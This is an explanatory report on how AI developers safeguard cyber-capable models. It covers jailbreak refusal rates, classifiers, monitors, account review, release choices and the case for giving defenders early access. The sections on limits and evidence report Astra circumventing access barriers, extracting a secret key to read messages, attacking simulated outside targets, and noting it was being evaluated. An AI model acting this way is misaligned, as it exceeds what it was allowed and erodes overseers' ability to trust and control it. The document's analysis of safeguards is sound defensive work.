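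### Training the model to refuse

Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's refusals and other safeguards. To make Astra harder to jailbreak, OpenAI trained it on attacks produced by other models. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse most dual-use cyber requests in a stricter setting, and the company uses that setting for accounts it considers higher risk.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacking models wrote the test's fixed set of prompts, half of which came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. The test measured only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that protect the public version.

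The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage somewhat because, as OpenAI notes, the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. Sol's low score is therefore a poor measure of how often it complies with harmful requests from ordinary users. Cyber was Astra's weakest category in this test, perhaps because legitimate security work so often resembles an attack. Astra refused at least 97% of the biological requests and about 95% or more of the violent ones.

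An attacker can keep trying even if the model refuses 91.5% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 83% (1 − 0.915^20). It would pass 50% by the eighth attempt. OpenAI's margin of error for the refusal rate is 88.4% to 94.4%, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be between about 68% and 92%.

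Independence is an assumption that could be wrong in either direction. If a few techniques nearly always work on Astra and the rest never do, an attacker who knows one that works would succeed at once, and others could fail 20 times. Attackers also learn from refusals, which could make their later attempts better than their first. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, which is encouraging because these attackers differed considerably from those used in training.

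An attack also takes much more than one unsafe answer. A criminal may need dozens of useful answers in a row, and the classifiers may stop some of them. The 83% figure is therefore best understood as a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

### Training the model to respect limits

Developers also train models to respect limits on their actions, because refusing bad requests does not prevent harm by the second route, where the user may have asked for something innocent. In one OpenAI test, models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously out of bounds, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

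Astra's 34 flags amount to a rate of 0.063%, so a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. Few of those would involve anything like a cyber attack, but the number shows why a widely used model needs monitoring even if it nearly always behaves well.

AISI found more worrying behaviour when it gave Astra difficult cyber challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to results published by OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, but users won't always think to include such an instruction. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this had influenced Astra's behaviour.

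### Classifiers on requests and actions

A classifier can block a harmful answer that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic and OpenAI both use two stages to keep the cost manageable. A quick detector screens all traffic, and a separate model examines whatever is flagged more closely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June, says the detector reads the model's internal activity. If the second stage confirms the flag, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

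On the exploit-development benchmark ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But they took an average of 27 turns to do so, and the model may have completed some useful work first. The benchmark tasks were also straightforward, which makes them easier to recognise than requests from a criminal disguising an attack.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to make disguising harmful ones less useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. For example, if a classifier blocks questions about finding flaws as well as requests for exploits, an attacker who partly evades it may get only an answer about a known flaw, and would need a better jailbreak to get an exploit.

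If a hypothetical classifier caught 90% of the unsafe answers that got past Astra's refusals, and its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would fall from 83% to about 16%. The assumption about mistakes is optimistic, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model may get past the classifier too. Attackers can also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI now monitors more context for high-risk users, partly to catch activity spread across conversations.

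For the public release of Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model. It runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. On some developer interfaces, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically stop the task. One interface has no such monitoring because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

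### Reviewing accounts

OpenAI reviews accounts for patterns that no single request reveals, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. It can respond by watching the account more closely, tightening safeguards, asking the user to apply for trusted access, or banning the user. It also lets businesses that build products on its models label each request with an identifier for the user who made it, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

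Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that each failed jailbreak has a 20% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. An attacker with one account would have about a 32% chance of succeeding before losing it, however many times they were willing to try (0.085 / (0.085 + 0.915 × 0.2)). With three accounts, the chance rises to about 68%. The 20% is invented and the calculation again assumes independent attempts, but it suggests that making it harder for banned people to return is nearly as important as catching them.

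A criminal could also take over a trusted security worker's account, which is one reason OpenAI requires individual members of its trusted access programme to turn on extra account security. Privacy is another limit, because a developer can't review conversations it has agreed not to keep. Anthropic chose to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks. It says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has a real downside in its dealings with customers.

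### Choices about release

A developer has four main ways to release or withhold a very capable model. They differ mostly in who can use its advanced cyber skills.

| Choice | Example | Who gets the advanced cyber skills | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Astra in August 2026 | Only the developer and its testers | The weights can still be stolen, and the model can still cause harm during internal use |
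| Release it to a few | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected partners | A partner's account or staff may be compromised |
| Release two versions | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Selected partners, through Mythos 5 | A jailbreak of the public version may unlock the full model |
| Release it widely with advanced cyber work blocked | GPT-6 Astra | Selected testers at first, then more vetted defenders | A jailbreak may unlock the blocked skills |

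Withholding a model is the surest way to prevent customers from misusing it, but it also denies them everything else the model can do. Releasing it to a few customers lets some defenders benefit and lets the developer find problems while there are few users. A trouble-free trial is weak evidence that a wider release would be safe, because carefully chosen partners are unlikely to attack the safeguards as persistently as criminals would.

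Anthropic's two versions are the same model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, including partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive programme. Fable 5 went to everyone else. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because its classifiers sent nearly all the cyber work in tests to that older model. This argument depends on the classifiers catching cyber requests, since any they miss go to the more capable model.

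Anthropic also adopted the two-version approach without a formal finding of extreme danger. Its legal compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk, and the company placed Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still need human input to carry out large operations. It added the extra safeguards because the model had done so well in tests.

OpenAI's arrangement for Astra is similar to Anthropic's, despite the different names. The public gets a model that refuses or blocks advanced cyber work, while Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners initially got Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Both companies use the same capable model for the public and for specialists, so the public's safety depends on classifiers, refusals and account checks. Fable 5 has the practical advantage that a weaker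 model usually answers blocked requests.

Developers can also change which requests each version allows. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests. By September, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, although Anthropic says it was designed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5.

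### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

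According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. The company later said the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. It also quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so the government could lift the control.

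The suspension followed a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic's statements mention no real attack that used it. The dispute was over how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested older models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak like this justified withdrawing a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

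Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and in its first statement it described the finding only as known, minor vulnerabilities and didn't mention an exploit. But its comparison with other models is the right test of uplift. If Haiku 4.5 can do the same work, the jailbreak added very little to what attackers could already do. A government that has just learned of a jailbreak may reasonably want to know whether it allows anything worse, though a total suspension is a blunt way to get time to investigate.

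Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June. It had lifted the controls on Fable 5 by 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July.

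### Rapid response after release

The case shows how a developer can respond to a jailbreak found after release. Anthropic is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and invites researchers to submit them through a dedicated programme. OpenAI has a 24-hour response team. Responding quickly limits how long a jailbreak remains useful, but the developer has to learn about the jailbreak first, and criminals have good reason to keep a working one secret. Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't remove any exploits that people have already built with it.

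Developers need a way to decide which jailbreak reports are urgent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a scale based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. If governments had already accepted such a scale, the argument in June could have been more about those scores and less about whether any jailbreak at all is acceptable.

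### What would show that the safeguards are sufficient?

Developers need evidence that breaking the safeguards is so slow, expensive or risky that the model gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. No developer can reasonably promise that nobody will ever jailbreak its model. Anthropic considers preventing every jailbreak probably impossible, and OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks that work across many different requests will always exist.

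OpenAI's best published evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. One part used computing equivalent to running a single A100 chip for about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. The attackers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which real attackers can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies then reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

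Those criteria are useful because they take into account whether a jailbroken model can still do capable work. Some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so much that they would help an attacker very little, but a refusal rate would still count these jailbreaks as safeguard failures.

The outside companies' result is hard to interpret without knowing how long they spent and how skilled they were. A more informative test would give independent experts a fixed budget, ordinary accounts and a realistic target, then report how much time and how many accounts they needed to get a working exploit. A second team could attempt the same target with freely available tools. If the first team did no better, the safeguards would have removed most of the uplift. OpenAI's internal report on its safeguards may include a similar test, but the company publishes only a summary.

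Evidence about unauthorised actions is harder to gather because the worst ones should be very rare. To be 95% confident that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks without any dangerous action. The model would also have to behave in testing as it does in real use. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that 41% to 51% of Astra's samples at high reasoning settings included a statement that it was being evaluated. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

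Some of the most useful evidence will therefore come only after release: how many serious jailbreaks outsiders report, how long each one worked, and how often the developer finds misuse that its safeguards missed. A developer could make this evidence more credible by stating beforehand which results would lead it to restrict the model again. OpenAI promises to slow down when its protections are insufficient, but its launch documents for Astra give no such thresholds.

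## Why might giving defenders access first reduce harm?

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected defenders the first access to their models' most advanced cyber skills, instead of withholding those skills from everybody. Anthropic predicts in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for defenders, that such skills will soon spread, possibly to people who won't use them safely. It argues that defenders who act before then could gain a "durable advantage". Whether the advantage lasts depends largely on how quickly defenders patch the flaws they find and users install the patches.

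### The argument step by step

The case for a head start has four premises:

1. Defenders control the code. Clinicbook's maker can have a model search each new version before any patient uses it, while a criminal normally has to wait for the release.
2. One patch can protect many systems. The maker corrects the missing check once, and every surgery can install the result.
3. Flaws are finite, or new ones appear slowly, so each one that defenders remove leaves fewer for attackers.
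4. Defenders who get a better model first can find and remove flaws before attackers have tools good enough to find them.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) adds that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. Saxe accepts most of these premises but opposes restricting access, which shows that the premises alone don't justify making the public wait.

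*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between attackers and defenders over each flaw, in which each side can attempt one step per round. Attackers have to find the flaw and write an exploit before they can strike. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. If every step succeeded at the first attempt, attackers would strike in the third round and the software's maker would release the patch in the fourth. Giving both sides a better AI model makes them faster, but attackers still finish first. If defenders start a few rounds earlier, they can finish before attackers do.

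In this model, the developer chooses how long to give only defenders access to the new AI system, weighing the reduction in harm against the drawbacks of delaying the public release. Some period of defender-only access worked best across the range of capabilities that Landolt and colleagues considered. They took that range from a panel of language models playing experts, so the result is better evidence for giving defenders access first than for any particular number of months. They also assume that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got, which real defenders can't. They regard this assumption as cautious because it makes defenders look stronger even without a head start.

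### What happens when both sides invest more

People use the term "offence-defence balance" for several things, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

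*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. An attacker might need $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, but $6 million would not necessarily overcome a defender who has spent $2 million. Suppose the defender's first $1 million pays for a wall along half of a border, and invaders go around it. Another $1 million closes the gap, and the full wall is much more than twice as useful as half of it.

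They apply the same idea to zero-days, the flaws that only attackers know about. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number that attackers find and D the number that defenders find. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is A × (N − D) / N. In a system with 10 flaws, attackers can expect 1.6 zero-days if each side finds two flaws, and 2.5 if each finds five. The expected number falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all 10.

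When attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws in a piece of software, they seldom find the same ones, so better tools for finding flaws mostly give attackers more zero-days (flaws that defenders don't know about). Once defenders find most of the flaws, attackers struggle to find any that defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It suggests that powerful search tools could make the world more dangerous for a while and then safer. Giving defenders access to these tools first could shorten or avoid the dangerous period.

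The model makes the strong assumptions that no new flaws appear and that the number each side finds grows in direct proportion to its effort until none are left. The pattern held when Garfinkel and Dafoe allowed for diminishing returns and for the two sides tending to find the same flaws. But the model also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as a defender finds it, before anyone has written or installed a patch.

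### A hundred flaws

A small addition to the model shows how much patching matters. Suppose a group of widely used programs contains 100 flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find a share d. Of the flaws that defenders find, a share p gets patched in time, meaning before attackers can use them. The number that attackers can use is then:

100 × a × (1 − d × p)

If defenders patch everything they find (p = 1) and both sides search equally well, the result is Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. The number of usable flaws peaks at 25, when each side finds half of all flaws, and falls to zero when each side finds them all. The results are much worse for defenders when patching is slower.

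| Situation (all figures invented) | Attackers find | Defenders find | Patched in time | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have older tools | 30% | 30% | 60% | 24.6 |
| Defenders get a better model first | 30% | 90% | 60% | 13.8 |
| Attackers catch up | 90% | 90% | 60% | 41.4 |
| Attackers catch up, but patching has improved | 90% | 90% | 95% | About 13 |

The head start nearly halves the number of usable flaws while it lasts. When attackers catch up, the number rises well above its starting value of 24.6, even though defenders still find 90% of the flaws. To bring it back down to 24.6, defenders would have to patch in time about 81% of the flaws they find, up from 60%.

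A temporary head start can still help. If attackers would have got better tools anyway, it delays the period of greater harm and prevents criminals from carrying out some attacks in those months. But the benefit lasts only if defenders use the head start to patch faster. If both sides eventually found all of 100 flaws, attackers could use 40 if defenders patched 60% in time, but only five if they patched 95%. If defenders patched in time less than half of the flaws they found, there would be no turning point, and every improvement that both sides made in searching would leave attackers with more flaws to use.

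The head start can raise the patched share, because makers and users have longer to act before capable attackers arrive. They can also use the time to make lasting improvements, such as automatic updates. A programme that only gives makers a longer list of flaws may not raise the patched share or lead to lasting improvements.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw prevents attacks only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted for a similar reason that searching for flaws was worth the effort. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, he thought attackers were unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender found, so even a large defensive search would remove few of the flaws attackers had found.

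Two studies from 2017 give some support to his doubt. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

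*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, independent parties had reported 12.7% at least twice. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures are corrected. An earlier version gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person.

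Rediscoveries can also happen close together. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, went unnoticed for three years until two separate teams found it within days of each other.

The studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers, which probably include many of the easier flaws, since a finder who wants a reward has little reason to spend months on a difficult one. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study started with a secret collection of flaws and looked at which became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government stockpiling most want to know how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw in secret, which RAND's figures can't show directly.

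Neither result shows that the overlap between the flaws defenders and attackers find must stay low. If the two sides search independently, the share of attackers' finds that defenders remove will be about the same as the share of all flaws that defenders find, whether that is 6% or 90%. The 2017 figures come from a time when searching for flaws depended on scarce human experts, and AI could reduce that dependence.

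AI could also lead attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that the two sides' findings might overlap more with highly optimised tools than with human searchers, which would favour defenders. Complete overlap would cut the 24.6 usable flaws in the table's first row to 12, because defenders would know about every flaw that attackers found. In the third row, it would only cut 41.4 to 36.

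In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents built on ten models to find bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, in 20 open-source projects. The agents reported similar types of bug to each other, but different types from those the projects' maintainers had fixed. Even among bugs of the same type, the findings from repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. If this also holds for security flaws, years of human maintenance may have left many of the flaws that an attacker's model would find, and a defender using a similar model would have a better chance of finding them first.

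Defenders' head start is also limited because attackers may not need the best model to find the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models below the frontier on 95 vulnerabilities that AI had already discovered. Together, the models found 84 in forty runs. Four runs of the best single model found 65, while twelve runs split between three cheap models found 70 for about half the price. A smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), used six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

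Finding a flaw again is easier than finding it for the first time. In tests of whether a known flaw can be found again, the researchers already know that the program contains a serious flaw and can pick the correct report out of many mistaken or trivial ones. An attacker doesn't have that help. The results still suggest that defenders may not be the only ones who know about a flaw for long.

### Do flaws run out?

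OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, is a good test of whether defenders can use up the supply of vulnerabilities. In his dissertation, Ozment found evidence that the rate at which people detected vulnerabilities in OpenBSD was falling over time, which is consistent with careful maintenance gradually removing them. But in 2026 Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

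A falling rate of discovery may therefore mean that few flaws are left, or only that people have found most of what their current methods can find. In the second case, a better tool can find more. There is some evidence, however, that well-searched code does have fewer flaws left. R&D World reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview found only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, in the 178,000 lines of the data-transfer program curl, where earlier AI tools had found more.

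Paina and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary bugs run out slowly, so a program could keep yielding old ones for a decade. They took copies of the 20 projects from the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They estimated from the rate of repair that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the bugs in those copies within five years, and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten.

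Additional computing power brings diminishing returns. When Paina and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna more time to reason, its cost rose about sixteenfold, from $8 to $131, while the share of the maintainers' bugs that it found rose a little over threefold, from 5.3% to 17.3%. The best configuration found 20.8%. These results are far below the 90% in the invented example, although maintainers' bugs are a poor guide to how many security flaws an agent would find. If defenders are still on the left of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, giving both sides better tools at once would help attackers more.

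*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows that defenders will eventually stop every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each open one keeps some chance of being discovered, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. If new attacks keep appearing, defenders may eventually stop each one without the system ever being fully protected. The paper studies attacks on AI systems, but the same logic applies to other software.

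### Are patches fast enough?

Attackers have become much quicker to exploit software flaws. According to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, were using the flaw before a patch existed.

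This average covers only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, and a few that they used secretly for months could lower it a lot. Installing patches faster wouldn't be enough on its own, since a surgery can't install a patch that doesn't exist. When a flaw has no patch, defenders do better only if someone on their side finds it before attackers do, and early access is meant to help them do that.

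Even after a patch exists, organisations take weeks to apply it. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a compilation on a personal website, puts the average repair time for serious flaws at roughly 48 to 76 days and shows little improvement over the years. It cites reports by the security company Edgescan, so the figure is second-hand, but even half that time would be far too long if attackers need only days to exploit a flaw.

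Open-source projects may have a worse problem. In Paina and colleagues' study, people and AI models judged about 85% of the agents' findings to be real bugs. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of those bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Maintainers presumably fix dangerous security flaws sooner than other bugs, so this estimate overstates the delay for those flaws. Still, the study shows that better searches can produce far more work than a project's volunteers can do.

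Finding flaws faster is not enough to reduce harm if defenders cannot also repair them faster. A team that receives five valid reports a week and can repair six keeps up. If a new model raises the reports to 20 a week and the team still repairs six, its backlog grows by 14 flaws a week, or 728 a year. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this situation. An overloaded team also gets worse at choosing which flaws to repair first, and a growing backlog in one system raises the risk for others connected to it.

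Faster repair alone is not enough. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of attackers targeting an unpatched flaw can multiply the longer it stays open, much as one case of a disease leads to others. Once a defender improves patching enough, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of attackers can grow faster than the defender finds flaws. A sensible programme would have to fund both discovery and repair.

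Software makers can also speed up patches only so much. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, warned that teams trying to deploy a patch within two hours were solving the wrong problem, R&D World reported. Teams that skip testing whether a patch breaks something else may introduce worse bugs than they fix. He recommended designing networks so that a flaw in one part doesn't give an attacker access to the rest.

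### Patches that reveal the flaw

Finding flaws can backfire, because each patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. According to Landolt and colleagues, the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Coordinated disclosure, which customarily keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, relied on users having time to update before attackers could use the patch to find the flaw.

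The worked example can be changed to cover the worst case, in which attackers learn about every flaw that defenders find but don't patch in time. Attackers find 30% of the flaws by themselves, and defenders still patch in time 60% of the flaws they find.

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If defenders find 30, 12 of those remain open and attackers can use them all. Attackers also find 21 of the 70 that defenders missed, so they can use 33 in total. If defenders instead find 90, 36 remain open and attackers find three of the other 10, so they can use 39. In this example, tripling the number of flaws defenders find slightly increases the number attackers can use.

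A flaw that defenders did not know about had a 30% chance of being found by attackers. Once defenders find it and release a patch, which reveals the flaw, it has a 40% chance of staying open. Finding more flaws reduces the number that attackers can use only if the share that defenders fail to patch in time is smaller than the share that attackers would have found anyway.

That condition becomes much easier to meet as attackers improve. If they could find 90% of the flaws on their own, raising the defenders' share from 30% to 90% would reduce the total from 75 to 45, even with the same slow patching. This is a good reason to search now if attackers are expected to have powerful models soon. Someone who expects them to stay weak for years should worry more about what the patches reveal.

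In practice, disclosure is less harmful than this worst case, because software makers keep a flaw secret while they write the patch, and attackers don't study every update. Counting flaws also doesn't show how many people remain exposed. If 95% of surgeries have installed a patch, attackers can still use the flaw, but against far fewer patients.

### Old machines, new code and a single way in

Some systems will never get a patch. A hospital scanner may run an operating system its maker no longer supports, or a factory may be unable to stop a machine long enough to update it. If a fifth of the flaws in the invented example were in such systems, the share patched in time could not exceed 80%. If both sides found 90% of the flaws, attackers could then use at least 25 flaws, slightly more than they could before anyone had the better model.

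Other systems can be patched, but their owners don't install the patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology. It observes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. If attackers invest and defenders don't, attackers gain the advantage whatever the shape of the curve. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares a case in which AI makes both sides four times as fast with one in which only attackers use it. In the second case, the expected number of open vulnerabilities rises substantially. A small doctor's surgery with no technical staff may face attackers who use AI while having no AI defence of its own, even if the maker of its software has the best model available.

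The number of new flaws may also be growing. Paina and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents now produce code faster than people can review it. Defenders could use the same models to check that code before release, but somebody has to pay for the checks and act on the results. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defence would win decisively in the long run if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. Whether defenders can outpace new flaws is at least as uncertain as whether they can find a large majority of the existing ones.

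An attacker needs only one way in, so risk can fall more slowly than the number of flaws. Suppose each usable flaw has an independent 5% chance of letting an attacker into a particular company. With 41 usable flaws, the chance that at least one works is about 88% (1 − 0.95^41). With 13, it is about 49%, so removing two thirds of the flaws cuts the risk by less than half. Patching also doesn't prevent the many intrusions that start without an exploit. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that only 32% of the intrusions Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025 started with one.

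Defenders can still stop an attack after the intruder gets in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race in which intruders try to get past a series of defences before defenders detect them. In this model, a small change in the two sides' relative speed affects the chance of a breach as much as a very large change in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking an account after failed logins. These measures work on a hospital scanner that nobody can patch, and they don't require access to a frontier model.

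### Who should get the head start, and for how long?

Specialists disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites researchers who expected in 2025 that AI agents would benefit attackers more, partly because defensive tools are poor at predicting how attacks will happen. The paper concludes that defenders need their own offensive agents to identify which flaws attackers are likely to exploit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether developing AI for defence is a net benefit, since the same work may help attackers. Until this is settled, the practical dispute is about who should have the tools.

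*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) states that an exclusive head start helps only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers get a comparable model and before the public release. If a software maker needs five months to find its flaws and get patches installed, and attackers need eight months to find a substitute, the maker has three months to spare. If attackers steal the weights or buy access through a reseller in the third month, they have the model before the patches are installed. Defenders with little money and no place on the early-access programme are still waiting at that point, so a restriction can delay them for longer than it delays a well-funded criminal group.

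Saxe objects to restriction for much the same reason. He expects serious attackers to avoid monitored services and use open-weight models instead, so he would make strong cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay a generation behind during defenders' head start. Their disagreement with Saxe therefore depends largely on how far openly available models lag behind closed ones.

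The case for early access is strongest for the makers of widely used software. They control the code, one of their patches can protect millions of machines, and there are few enough of them for an AI developer to vet. They also need the time most, because they have to write and test the patches that everyone else waits for. The case is weaker for giving early access only to a consultancy or a bank, because finding flaws in their own systems mostly protects themselves and their clients. Small organisations mainly need the patches and help installing them.

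Defenders may have little time to prepare. In May 2026 Lee Klarich, the technology chief of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven exploits became the norm, R&D World reported. That period ended by October, but the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw that autumn mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. Defenders may therefore have had somewhat longer than Klarich expected to fix unknown flaws, but too little time to fix the known ones.

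## How do defender access programmes work, and what have they achieved?

Developers use defender access programmes to offer trusted access to their models. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino et al., 2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a broader strategy called "differential access", which takes three forms. Under Promote Access, a developer offers lower-risk capabilities openly and encourages important defenders to adopt them. Under Manage Access, it controls who gets medium-risk capabilities and gives certain defenders access first. Under Deny by Default, it withholds the riskiest capabilities unless it has a reason to make an exception. Even under this approach, defenders get priority so that they can prepare for attackers who obtain similar capabilities.

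For example, a tool that explains Clinicbook's latest patch could go to everyone, while one that checks whether a reported flaw is real could go to verified security staff. A tool that autonomously attacks a hospital's network might go to a handful of testers. One model can do all three jobs, so developers have to classify tasks as well as users.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because it had no safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days, nearly all without human guidance. In one case, it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

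When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so that they could search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Most of the support on offer was therefore in credits, which are more useful for finding flaws than for paying volunteers to fix them.

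In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, based in more than 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if access is scarce.

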